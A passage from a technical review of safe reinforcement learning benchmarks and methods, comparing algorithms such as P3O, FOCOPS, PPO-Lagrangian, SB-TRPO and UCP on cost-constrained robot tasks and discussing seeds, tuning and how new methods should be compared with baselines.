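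Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost oscillating around 25. CRAX levelled off after about 1 million steps and Safety-Gymnasium after about 1.9 million, near the end of the run. CRAX also overshot the cost limit less. Its initial reward was about −10, compared with −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. This gap in initial reward comes from the learning code. OmniSafe's untrained policy can output very large motor commands, and the environment penalizes the effort before MuJoCo trims the commands to the permitted range. CRAX keeps the commands in range from the beginning.

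The match is encouraging, but it covers one robot, one algorithm and a task with no obstacles, so it can't show whether collisions with hazards behave alike in the two simulators. Tomilin and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and note that MJX and ordinary MuJoCo calculate contacts differently.

### Which algorithms did well

The main experiments compare PPO with seven methods that take cost into account, all with a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds. An algorithm wins a task level if it earns the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. The eight tasks have three levels each, so there are 24 possible wins.

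| Algorithm | Wins (of 24) | Levels on which it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 (71%) |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 (83%) |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 (58%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 (96%) |
| PPO | 2 | 3 (12%) |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 19 (79%) |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 12 (50%) |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 6 (25%) |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest, but it often gave up a lot of reward. On level 2 of Goal, it earned a reward of 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, less than a third of the allowed cost, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. PPO earned only 30.0 there, so its reward is again not an upper limit for safe agents.

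FOCOPS did well with Point and the arm but barely learned to walk. Its reward on level 1 of Pathway was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O, and its reward on Lift never exceeded 0.4. Nine of its 20 safe results come from Pathway, Velocity and Lift, where it was safe largely because it hardly moved.

An algorithm can also win with almost no reward. On level 3 of Lift, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because every other safe algorithm earned 0.0. PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 136, so the robot could walk, but no algorithm taught it to walk on only the two permitted feet.

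The strict cost limit of 25 also affects which method wins. FOCOPS had the highest reward of any constrained method on level 1 of Goal, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won. If costs up to 5% over the limit counted as safe, P3O would still have eight wins, but CRPO and FOCOPS would have five each and PPO-Lagrangian one.

Sauté RL's poor results depend partly on one setting, the discount applied to its safety budget. In a separate test on Goal and Push, a value of 0.95 produced costs of 84 to 100, while 0.999 produced very low costs but a reward below zero. The main experiments use 0.99, which still produced costs far over the limit on both tasks.

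### Stored data, easier levels and images

SafeOR-Gym's three weakest algorithms were off-policy, but SAC-Lagrangian, which is also off-policy, did much better in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues tested it on level 1 of Goal, Reach and Height and on Ant Velocity, and it stayed within the cost limit on all four. It earned a reward of 4,988 on Height, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Goal and Ant Velocity it was overcautious, with costs of 5.4 and 0.4, and earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian.

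The off-policy setup here differs somewhat from the usual one. The replay buffer holds a million steps, but 2,048 robots fill it, so it contains only the latest 488 or so from each, less than half of a 1,000-step episode. The algorithm trains on each stored step about 16 times, compared with 256 times in the typical setup described earlier. The data is therefore quite recent, which may help the multiplier and the critics stay accurate. Off-policy training was about three times slower. On Reach, a run took 41 minutes with unconstrained SAC and 13 with PPO.

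In HASARD, agents learned better safe policies by starting with the easier levels. The benefit was less consistent in CRAX. Dividing the same number of steps equally among the three levels helped on Pathway and Height, helped every method tested except PID-Lagrangian on Reach, and didn't help on Goal.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried training PPO without a constraint for half of the steps and then switching to a safe algorithm. This worked on Pathway, where agents trained with a safe algorithm from the start had been too cautious. On Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit after the switch, so what the agent had learned while ignoring cost was hard to undo.

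Most of the tasks remain unsolved when the agent has to learn from images. It receives one colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels at each step, and a single frame can't show how fast anything is moving.

### How many seeds are enough

Because CRAX is fast, Tomilin and colleagues could measure how much results vary by chance. They ran 20 seeds on level 1 of all eight tasks and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average score, a range meant to contain the true average in 95% of such experiments. They report half the width of the interval as a percentage of the average score, combining reward and cost.

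The figure was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Many published baselines use three seeds, including those on the *Benchmarks* results page of FSRL, another code library for safe learning. If an algorithm's average reward is 50 and the figure is 40%, the interval runs from 30 to 70, which is too wide to separate most competing methods.

Results from three seeds can also look more certain than they are. On Reach and Push, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later ones did not.

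Tomilin and colleagues conclude that adding seeds beyond five gains little on most tasks. That is debatable. The usual formula for half the width is

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of seeds, $s$ measures the spread between runs, and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. If the spread stays the same, going from five seeds to ten cuts the width by about 42%, so 22% would become 13%. They use ten seeds for their own main results, with intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

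*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is stricter. It says that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 may be too few if a few runs differ greatly from the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study of Atari games in which comparing averages from five runs per task made a meaningless change look like an improvement more than half the time. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) estimates that its own experiments would need at least 20 to 50 times more computing to give reliable intervals. CRAX offers a speed-up of that order, but much of the benefit is lost if researchers use it all for longer runs instead of more runs.

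### One setting that changes the ranking

CRAX's PPO settings come from Brax, a library whose defaults suit walking robots with no safety constraint. Tomilin and colleagues varied them one at a time on level 1 of Goal, Push and Reach, with three seeds and 300 million steps. The setting that mattered most on Push was PPO's clip range, the $\epsilon$ in its clipped objective. The main experiments use 0.3. These are the rewards on Push:

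| Clip range | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (used in the main results) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping, earned a reward of 50.3 in the same test. It did best on all three levels of Push in the main results, but at level 1 all three of these methods did much better than FOCOPS with a smaller clip range, even PPO's usual 0.2. Costs stayed between 24.9 and 25.9, so the extra reward didn't come from taking many more risks, though only PPO-Lagrangian was under the limit with a range of 0.1. The test used only three seeds, but reward more than doubled for all three methods.

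Tuning also helped FOCOPS. When Tomilin and colleagues weakened its penalty on changing the policy, its reward on Push rose from 52.8 to 71.2 after 500 million steps, still below what the other three earned in 300 million steps with the smaller clip range. Half of FOCOPS's six wins come from Push, where its rivals had a poor setting for ordinary learning, so its wins there are weak evidence that its way of handling cost is better.

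No single setting suits every method. Raising the bonus for random actions, another PPO setting, from 0.005 to 0.02 increased reward on Push to between 70 and 75 for the three PPO-based methods but cut it to 29.3 for FOCOPS. Tuning affected cost much less than reward. On Goal and Push, the two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the cost limit in almost every configuration, so poor tuning would hardly show in their safety scores.

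### Violations during training

To compare how far algorithms break the limit while they learn, Tomilin and colleagues add a measure called cumulative violation, which averages the excess over the limit for the whole run:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt .$$

Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0 means that the measured cost never exceeded the limit, and a value of 1 means that it exceeded the limit by 25 on average.

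Safety Gym's cost rate can hide violations that this measure counts. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and an agent has a cost of 45 for half of its training and 5 for the other half. Its average cost is 25, so its cost rate is just within the limit, but its cumulative violation is $0.5 \times 20/25 = 0.4$. Ray and colleagues had decided against counting only the excess over the limit, but the two measures are more useful together than either is alone.

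A companion measure, reward efficiency, shows how early an algorithm learned. It is the average reward over the run divided by the best final reward that any constrained method in the comparison achieved. An agent that earned nothing for half the run and then matched the best method would score 0.5. Adding a better method to the comparison would lower the other methods' scores, so scores are comparable only within one study.

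On level 1, P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PID-Lagrangian. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task with violations except Circle. Some of its fast learning happened while it was breaking the limit, which matters if training happens on a real robot.

PID-Lagrangian had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. This supports the claim by Stooke and colleagues that the controller damps overshoot, a benefit that would be hard to see in final scores.

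### Where the limit doesn't bind

On level 1 of Height and Pathway, none of the constrained methods exceeded the cost limit at any point in training. Even PPO finished within it, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0. The constraint therefore does not rule out the behavior PPO learned, and at this level the two tasks measure ordinary learning ability. PPO also stayed within the limit on level 2 of Pathway, with a cost of 21.8. Its two wins are on level 1 of Height and level 2 of Pathway.

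Sensible constrained methods should do about as well as PPO in such cases. PPO-Lagrangian did on Pathway, but on Height its reward was 2,793 at a cost of 6.4, compared with PPO's reward of 5,230. The gap is surprising because PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero and rises only when the estimated cost is too high. Noisy estimates from individual batches may have raised the multiplier even though the measured average stayed under the limit, or the PPO-Lagrangian runs may have learned less well by chance.

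### What CRAX leaves out

Tomilin and colleagues test only limits on the average total cost per episode, although the environments could support stricter requirements. They also test no model-based methods, and every task has a single agent.

CRAX is also limited by its simulator, MJX. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MJX supports most of the main features of the original MuJoCo, but Tomilin and colleagues found that it lacked some types of collision between rigid bodies, which restricts the scenes they can build.

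## How new methods are compared with old baselines

Researchers who propose a safe-learning algorithm usually rerun older ones on the same tasks and show that the new one does better. How much such a result means depends on the cost limit the older algorithms had to meet, whose code the researchers ran and how much they tuned it. *SB-TRPO*, from December 2025, compares a new method with ten baselines at a limit of zero. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compares its method with seven at the usual limit of 25.

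| | *SB-TRPO* | Moghimi and Ávila Pires |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 10, from 2017 to 2024 | 7, with ways of handling cost from 2019 to 2022 |
| Code for the baselines | SafePO | OmniSafe |
| Tuning of the baselines | None (library defaults) | Three discount factors and three critic learning rates |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Training steps | 20 million | 3 million for navigation and Humanoid, 1 million for the other velocity tasks |
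| Cost limit | 0 | 25 |
| Tasks | 7 | 22 |

Eight of the ten baselines in *SB-TRPO* are the constrained algorithms Ji and colleagues tested in 2023. The other two are P3O and C-TRPO, a 2024 variant of CPO. The paper leaves out CRPO on the grounds that its code isn't public, although OmniSafe includes a version of it.

### How SB-TRPO works

SB-TRPO is a modified TRPO that calculates two steps inside the trust region at each update, one that should raise reward the most and one that should cut cost the most. It then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to achieve 75% of the largest predicted cost reduction. For example, if the reward step would add 4 to the cost and the cost step would remove 8, the update must remove at least 6. SB-TRPO therefore puts five-sixths of the weight on the cost step, because $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 4 - \tfrac{5}{6} \times 8 = -6$.

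CPO ignores reward when its policy is too far over the cost limit, and *SB-TRPO* gives a small example in which this keeps it from finding the best policy. An agent has to enter a second state to earn its reward, and one of the two actions available there may incur a cost. The best policy enters and takes the harmless action. But CPO never learns to enter more often than it did at the start, because entering more often also raises the chance of the harmful action. If the initial policy enters half the time, CPO can earn at most half of the best policy's reward. SB-TRPO doesn't have to reduce cost as fast as possible in every update, so it can first learn to take the harmless action in the second state.

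For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that an idealized version of SB-TRPO reaches the lowest possible cost and, among policies with that cost, the highest reward. The proof doesn't cover the approximations needed for a neural network.

### A multiplier that can only rise

With a limit of zero, as in GUARD, the update for a Lagrange multiplier becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - 0)\big) = \lambda + \eta J_c \;\ge\; \lambda ,$$

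because cost is never negative. The multiplier can stay where it is, if a batch has no unsafe steps at all, but it can't fall. Take the three batch costs used earlier, 60, 40 and 10, with a learning rate of 0.01. At a limit of 25 the multiplier went to 0.35, then 0.50, then back to 0.35. At a limit of zero it goes to 0.60, 1.00 and 1.10, and if the agent is perfectly safe from then on, it stays at 1.10 for the rest of the run.

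A method that searches for the right trade-off between reward and cost can therefore adjust the penalty in only one direction, upward. The final penalty depends on how much cost the agent incurred throughout training, so an agent that learned slowly ends up with a heavier penalty than one that learned quickly, even if their current policies are equally safe. In SafePO, where Adam controls the size of each change, a steady cost adds about 0.035 to the penalty multiplier per update. Over the 1,000 updates in *SB-TRPO*, the multiplier could climb to about 35, at which point a single unsafe step outweighs the reward from about 16 goals.

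The PID version suffers less, because its proportional term can still fall when the cost does. Its running total can't.

CPO has no running total, but a limit of zero is a problem for it too. It usually can't find a zero-cost policy within the trust region, so it routinely ignores reward, which it should do only as an emergency measure. *SB-TRPO* measures the angle between each update and the direction that would raise reward fastest. For CPO and C-TRPO, the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so those updates left reward unchanged or reduced it. For SB-TRPO on Circle with Car, it was mostly between 60 and 70 degrees.

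The paper justifies the zero limit by pointing to applications where any violation is a catastrophe, such as a robot striking a person. An average cost of zero is a convenient way to write that requirement, since costs are never negative and can average zero only if unsafe steps practically never happen. The paper also argues that a limit of 25 is a tuning setting that researchers have mistaken for part of the problem.

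That is a good reason to study the zero-limit problem, but it also means that most of the baselines are running outside their intended use. *SB-TRPO* itself describes existing methods as designed mainly for softer constraints. The results can show which algorithm performs best with a limit of zero, but not which would perform best with a limit of 25.

### What happened at a limit of zero

These are the results for level 2 of Goal with Point. The last column gives the share of episodes without a single unsafe step.

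| Algorithm | Year | Reward | Cost | Fully safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2025 | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | 2017 | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| RCPO | 2018 | 0.0 | 12 | 85% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2019 | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2019 | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2020 | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| PCPO | 2020 | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |
| FOCOPS | 2020 | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| CUP | 2022 | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
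| P3O | 2022 | 0.1 | 36 | 64% |
| C-TRPO | 2024 | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

SB-TRPO earned far more reward than any other algorithm that was fully safe in at least half of its episodes, but those other algorithms were very weak. A robot that never moved would get zero reward and zero cost, which is better than CPO, PID-Lagrangian, PCPO and C-TRPO did on all three measures. Their rewards were negative because their robots ended up farther from the goal than they started. In videos of the same task with the Car robot, CPO and C-TRPO kept away from the area that contained the goal and the hazards.

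SB-TRPO's reward of 2.4 corresponds to about one goal per episode. Its average cost of 18 is also well above the target of zero. All of that cost comes from the 32% of episodes with a violation, which averaged about 56 unsafe steps each. *SB-TRPO* recommends adding other safeguards before anyone uses such a policy.

On the velocity tasks, some old baselines did at least as well as SB-TRPO. On Hopper, CPO earned a reward of 880 at zero cost and SB-TRPO earned 860 at a cost just above zero, a difference much smaller than the spread between seeds. On Swimmer, P3O earned more than twice the reward of SB-TRPO at a quarter of the average cost, though fewer of its episodes were fully safe (88% compared with 98%).

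The new method also had advantages unrelated to how it handles cost. Its one new setting, the 75%, came from a small search on the benchmark tasks, while the baselines ran on their defaults. It used 50 iterations of the approximate matrix inversion to calculate each step, while CPO, C-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian used 15. Unlike all the baselines, it also had no critics. On Swimmer, adding critics to SB-TRPO at the same 75% setting lowered its average reward, counting unsafe episodes as zero, from 48 to 0.7. Working without critics saves computing time, since SB-TRPO's updates took less than a twentieth as long as TRPO-Lagrangian's. But this difference from the baselines makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the new update rule.

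### An old method with newer parts

Moghimi and Ávila Pires separate these influences much better. Their algorithm, utility-constrained policies (UCP), builds on SAC and, like Sauté RL, lets the agent observe how much of its safety budget is left. It limits the average excess over the budget instead of the average cost. If $C$ is an episode's total cost and $b$ the budget, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\; 0)\big] \le 0 .$$

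The policy from earlier that incurs a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the rest exactly meets an average limit of 25, but it fails badly here, with an average excess per episode of $0.05 \times 475 = 23.75$. UCP draws a new budget between 0 and 30 for each training episode, so users can choose the budget afterwards without retraining.

Over five seeds of 1,000 test episodes each, UCP earned more reward than every OmniSafe baseline on all 16 navigation tasks and kept its average cost below 25 on each. Many of the gaps are large. On level 1 of Push with Car, UCP earned 11.3 and the best baseline earned 1.0. The velocity tasks leave much less room for improvement. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,024 and UCP earned 3,045.

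For the velocity tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the best of four budgets for UCP after training, which wasn't possible for the baselines. UCP's published reward of 3,290 on Ant comes from a budget of 0. With a budget of 25, its reward was 3,089, lower than PPO-Lagrangian's 3,167, although PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 27.9 was over the limit.

The most useful comparison is with UCP-NA, a stripped-down version of UCP. It is an ordinary Lagrangian method that limits average cost and doesn't observe a budget, but it keeps UCP's other parts. These include a critic that predicts the distribution of returns rather than only the average and, for navigation, critics trained on ten-step returns for both reward and cost. Both techniques are standard in ordinary reinforcement learning. Each table cell gives reward, then cost.

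| Task | SAC-Lagrangian (OmniSafe) | UCP-NA | UCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, Point | 16.5 / 24.2 | 28.5 / 26.2 | 25.4 / 12.0 |
| Goal 2, Point | 1.1 / 40.8 | 14.4 / 21.0 | 10.2 / 15.4 |
| Push 1, Point | 0.2 / 12.2 | 20.2 / 26.3 | 15.6 / 10.4 |
| Goal 1, Car | 15.4 / 31.7 | 36.7 / 19.2 | 33.3 / 11.0 |
| Button 1, Car | 1.8 / 28.9 | 9.6 / 25.9 | 6.4 / 15.4 |
| Push 2, Car | 0.6 / 33.6 | 12.5 / 43.9 | 5.3 / 12.4 |

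SAC-Lagrangian and UCP-NA handle cost in the same basic way, but UCP-NA's rewards are far higher, so most of UCP's lead in reward over the old baselines comes from a better underlying learning method rather than its new constraint. UCP-NA got higher rewards than UCP on 13 of the 16 navigation tasks, but it met the cost limit on only 5, while UCP met it on all 16. On four of the 11 tasks where UCP-NA failed, it was less than 5% over, so training it with a slightly lower limit might have kept it within the original one.

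The benchmark favors the highest reward at an average cost of no more than 25, and UCP isn't always the best of its variants by that rule. Another variant observes its remaining budget but limits the average cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained it separately for a budget of 25, and it met the limit on 9 navigation tasks and earned more reward than UCP on 6 of them. UCP's advantage is that it has fewer bad episodes, which a table of average rewards and costs would mostly hide. On level 1 of Goal with Car, 29% of UCP-NA's episodes exceeded a cost of 25, and those episodes had an average cost of 48. For UCP the figures were 9% and 31.

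The choice of old baselines also affects how large a new method's improvement looks. On the same task, the best OmniSafe baseline within the limit scored 18.7, so UCP's 33.3 is 78% higher. But Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that OmniSafe's developers had already published a score of 29.1 within the limit, using a model-based method from 2020. UCP's lead over that method is only 15%, and their main comparison doesn't show it.

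### The same algorithm in different libraries

The same algorithm can score differently in different libraries, because each library has its own settings and small departures from the original paper. Ji and colleagues checked SafePO by comparing it with older code on ten tasks. The table shows PPO-Lagrangian's normalized reward and cost in SafePO and in Safety Starter Agents, the library that OpenAI released with Safety Gym. A normalized cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

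| Task | SafePO | OpenAI's library |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1, Car | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.02 / 0.67 |
| Goal 1, Car | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Button 1, Point | 0.22 / 1.32 | 0.17 / 0.96 |
| Goal 1, Point | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| Ant Velocity | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.61 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 0.44 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.93 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 1.20 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
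| Swimmer Velocity | 0.57 / 1.11 | 0.38 / 1.18 |
| Walker2d Velocity | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.47 / 0.81 |

A new method that scored 0.60 / 0.95 on level 1 of Goal with Point would beat SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian, which earns less reward and exceeds the cost limit, but would lose to OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian, which earns more reward at a lower cost. A paper could honestly report either comparison as a result against "PPO-Lagrangian".

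Neither library is better on every task. OpenAI's code stayed within the limit on all four navigation tasks and SafePO on only two, but SafePO earned ten times the reward on Humanoid. The FOCOPS results are also mixed. Its original code stayed within the limit on all six velocity tasks, while SafePO's version exceeded it with Swimmer. However, the original exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, by a factor of six on Button with Car. Ji and colleagues give no measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

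The Safety-Gymnasium paper concludes that the SafePO library performs as well as older implementations or better. Each implementation's score is its average normalized reward over ten tasks divided by its average normalized cost. PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 in SafePO and 0.41 in OpenAI's library.

The ratio is a poor summary because it keeps rising as cost falls, even after the limit has been met. A policy with a reward of 0.70 and a cost of 0.90 gets a ratio of 0.78. A more cautious one with a reward of 0.30 and a cost of 0.20 gets 1.5, although both are within the limit and the first earns more than twice as much reward. The ratio can also rank an unsafe policy above a safe one. An unsafe policy at 0.90 / 1.20 gets 0.75, while a safe one at 0.60 / 0.90 gets 0.67. And because costs are averaged across tasks before dividing, a very low cost on one task can offset a violation on another. SafePO's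 lead comes from the velocity tasks, several of which have costs far below the limit. On the four navigation tasks alone, the same calculation gives 0.31 for SafePO and 0.47 for OpenAI's code.

Researchers also change the tasks themselves. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that several papers alter the simulator's time step or turn off the random layouts. Their examples include the 2024 paper behind CAL and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), by Li, Spaan and Kooij. Fixed layouts let agents memorize routes again, and a different time step changes how far a robot can travel in an episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires left the tasks unchanged, and they warn that their scores aren't directly comparable with those from the altered versions.

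### How much retuning helps

If the old baselines lose only because of bad settings, tuning them should close the gap with the new methods. The evidence is mixed and depends on which setting researchers change.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires searched over discount factors and critic learning rates for every OmniSafe baseline and found that the defaults were usually best. Rescaling the costs improved the off-policy methods on Push and Button, but no baseline's reward exceeded 1.3 on any of the four Push tasks, compared with 5.3 to 15.6 for UCP. Ordinary tuning therefore left most of the reward gap. UCP-NA's newer parts closed it, but its safety costs were often too high.

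In CRAX, by contrast, a smaller clip range alone more than doubled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push. Tomilin and colleagues ran that test for 300 million steps, so a good setting had far more time to take effect.

The limit is the most important setting for the baselines in *SB-TRPO*. The paper reran four of the ten baselines at a limit of 15 on four tasks. It scores them by "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with an unsafe step counts as zero. The table gives safe reward and the share of fully safe episodes on level 2 of Goal with Point.

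| Algorithm | Limit of 0 | Limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 / 79% | −0.18 / 82% |
| CPO | −1.3 / 86% | 0.29 / 69% |
| RCPO | −0.01 / 85% | 1.0 / 71% |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 / 88% | 1.2 / 66% |

SB-TRPO scored 1.6, with 68% of episodes fully safe. At a limit of zero, the best of these four baselines scored about 1.5 lower. At a limit of 15, C-TRPO scored 0.4 lower than SB-TRPO and RCPO 0.6 lower. Both were about as safe as SB-TRPO, and the spread between seeds was 0.5 for all three. On level 2 of Push with Point, RCPO and C-TRPO earned more safe reward than SB-TRPO at a limit of 15, but they were fully safe in about 60% of episodes, compared with 79% for SB-TRPO.

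With the looser limit, almost every Swimmer episode contained an unsafe step, and the safe reward fell to about zero. This was predictable, because a robot that may exceed the speed limit for 15 steps in every episode has an incentive to do so, and one unsafe step in an episode lowers the score as much as a thousand. The paper concludes that relaxing the limit makes the robots much less safe for little gain in reward. However, it tested no limit between 0 and 15, and a limit of 1 or 2 might have suited the baselines better than either.

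The multiplier can also be repaired directly. UCP limits the average excess over the budget, which can't be negative, so its multiplier would also be unable to fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a tiny excess, one millionth by default, and reduce the multiplier whenever the measured excess is smaller. On level 1 of Goal with Car and a budget of 0, UCP's reward was 13.3 without this tolerance, 26.2 with the default and 28.4 with a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, while the cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.8. A multiplier that can't fall may therefore halve an agent's reward. At a budget of 25, the tolerance hardly mattered.

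It covers one task and one algorithm, and the same fix would not work for every baseline in *SB-TRPO*. With a tiny tolerance, the multiplier can fall only after a batch with almost no cost. SafePO's batches contain 20 episodes. If 79% of episodes are fully safe, as with TRPO-Lagrangian on Goal, fewer than 1% of batches have no unsafe step ($0.79^{20} \approx 0.009$). In such tasks the limit would have to be clearly above zero.

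UCP is also sensitive to the number of multipliers it uses. It keeps separate multipliers for different budgets, and on the same task, at a budget of 5, its reward was 0.1 with four multipliers, 25.4 with 13 and 30.1 with 31. Such differences between versions of one algorithm are larger than most of those that papers report between different algorithms.

### The case for the old baselines, and against

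Some old algorithms are still very good. Between them, P3O (2022) and FOCOPS (2020) won most of the task levels in CRAX. UCP-NA is further evidence, since the Lagrangian approach from 2019 earns high rewards with good critics.

Shared libraries such as SafePO and OmniSafe also save researchers the work of reimplementing a rival's algorithm. Researchers who write their own version may introduce faults without noticing and so bias the comparison, whereas thousands of people have used these libraries and could report a fault. Results from a familiar algorithm such as PPO-Lagrangian give readers a rough idea of how hard a new task is.

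This continuity is weaker than it looks because PPO-Lagrangian in 2019 and in 2025 may differ in code, settings, robots and cost limit. The results for Goal with Point show that a difference in code alone can change whether the method passes or fails.

A long list of weak baselines can make a new method look closer to the state of the art than it is. SB-TRPO beat most of its ten baselines on level 2 of Goal with Car, with a reward of 2.1 at a cost of 18. Six months later, UCP reached a reward of 12.5 on the same task at a cost of 17.2, although its cost limit was 25 and it trained for less than a sixth as long. With its budget set to 0, UCP reached 3.5 at a cost of 3.1, so it also did better at avoiding violations, which is SB-TRPO's goal. The two papers measure results slightly differently, since *SB-TRPO* averages the last 50 training episodes and Moghimi and Ávila Pires evaluate UCP in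 separate tests. UCP was not available for comparison in 2025, but an older method in OmniSafe, PPO that ends an episode once the budget is used up, reached 6.6 on that task at a cost of 25.3, which shows that much higher rewards were possible.

Neither paper compares its method with either of two newer ones, CAL and the model-based SafeDreamer (2023). *SB-TRPO* describes model-based approaches as complementary to its own, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires set CAL's scores aside because they come from altered tasks. Those are reasonable explanations for leaving out the published scores, but running CAL's code on the standard tasks would have avoided the problem of altered tasks. Showing that two new methods each beat PPO-Lagrangian doesn't establish which of them is better.

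### What a fair comparison would include

The most informative baseline is an ordinary Lagrangian method with the same networks, critics and training data as the new method. UCP-NA is a good example of this. The table should also include the unconstrained version and a robot that does nothing, since several published baselines would perform worse than the idle robot.

Researchers should give baselines as many tuning runs as the new method, and should also tune the cost limit when the safety target is strict. If the target is zero violations, they could train each baseline at limits of 0, 1, 5 and 15 and report the result that scores best on the paper's own safety measure. If the target is an average cost of 25, every method should use that limit, and a method whose limit can be set after training should be scored at 25 as well as at its best setting.

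A paper that introduces a new method should cite the best known score on the unaltered task, whatever kind of method achieved it, and run the strongest recent competitor whose code is available. It should name the library and the version of each task, and give raw rewards and costs for every task, along with the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit.

All this takes a lot of computing. The baselines in *SB-TRPO* needed 350 runs of 20 million steps, or 7 billion steps in total, and running each at three more cost limits would add another 21 billion. At the speeds Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium, the extra runs would take between 12 and 49 days on one large machine. Using fewer baselines would help, since two that are carefully tuned and run at several limits would take less computing than ten with default settings and would be much harder to beat by accident.

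## What the suites have in common and what they leave unmeasured

| Suite | Year | Domain | What adds to the cost | Usual limit | Violations during training | Layouts vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 2019 | Robot navigation | Each unsafe step (0 or 1) | 25 | Cost rate | Yes |
| safe-control-gym | 2021 | Cart-pole and drones | Breaking a constraint at any step | 0 | Share of time in violation | No, but the physics can |
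| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 2022 | Robot navigation | Unsafe steps or contacts | 0.2 to 25 | Not scored | Not on Circle or Run |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | Navigation, speed limits, robot hands | Each unsafe step, mostly 0 or 1 | 25 | One chart for all tasks | On Goal, Push and Button |
| GUARD | 2023 | Navigation with nine robots | Being in a danger zone | 0 | Cost rate | Yes |
| DSRL | 2023 | Recorded robot and driving data | As in the source suites | 10 to 80 | Agents don't act in training | As in the source suites |
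| HASARD | 2025 | First-person video game | Harmful events, by severity | 5 or 50 | Not scored | On some tasks |
| SafeOR-Gym | 2025 | Industrial planning | Broken limits, often by size | 25 | Not scored | No floor layouts |
| CRAX | 2026 | Navigation and walking robots | Unsafe steps, some by severity | 25 | Cumulative violation | On some tasks |

Every suite except safe-control-gym judges a policy mainly by its average total cost per episode. Four of them set the cost limit at 25, although the cost can come from events as different as a step in a danger zone and an impossible instruction to a generator. The suites report violations during training in different units or not at all, so these can't be compared across suites.

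### Requirements that an average misses

An average limit of 25 can't separate a policy that costs 25 in every episode from one that costs 500 in every twentieth. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways of writing a safety constraint, several of which would separate them. One is the chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

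$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] ,$$

so a policy that averages 0.05 unsafe steps is unsafe in at most 5% of episodes. An average of 25 guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Enforcing a chance constraint through the average is also wasteful. The policy with the rare bad episodes already meets a 5% chance limit, at 500 times the average cost that the inequality would demand.

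Another option, not among the seven, is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, which Ray and colleagues mention under its usual name, conditional value at risk (CVaR). Over the worst 5% of episodes, the steady policy has an average cost of 25 and the erratic one 500, so this limit favours the steady policy. A chance constraint favours the erratic one because it is completely safe in 95% of episodes. Which is right depends on the harm. If any contact is a disaster, the number of unsafe episodes matters most, but if damage builds up with exposure, a long violation is much worse than a short one.

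CVaR has a close connection with the newest of the methods compared earlier. For an episode's total cost $C$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$,

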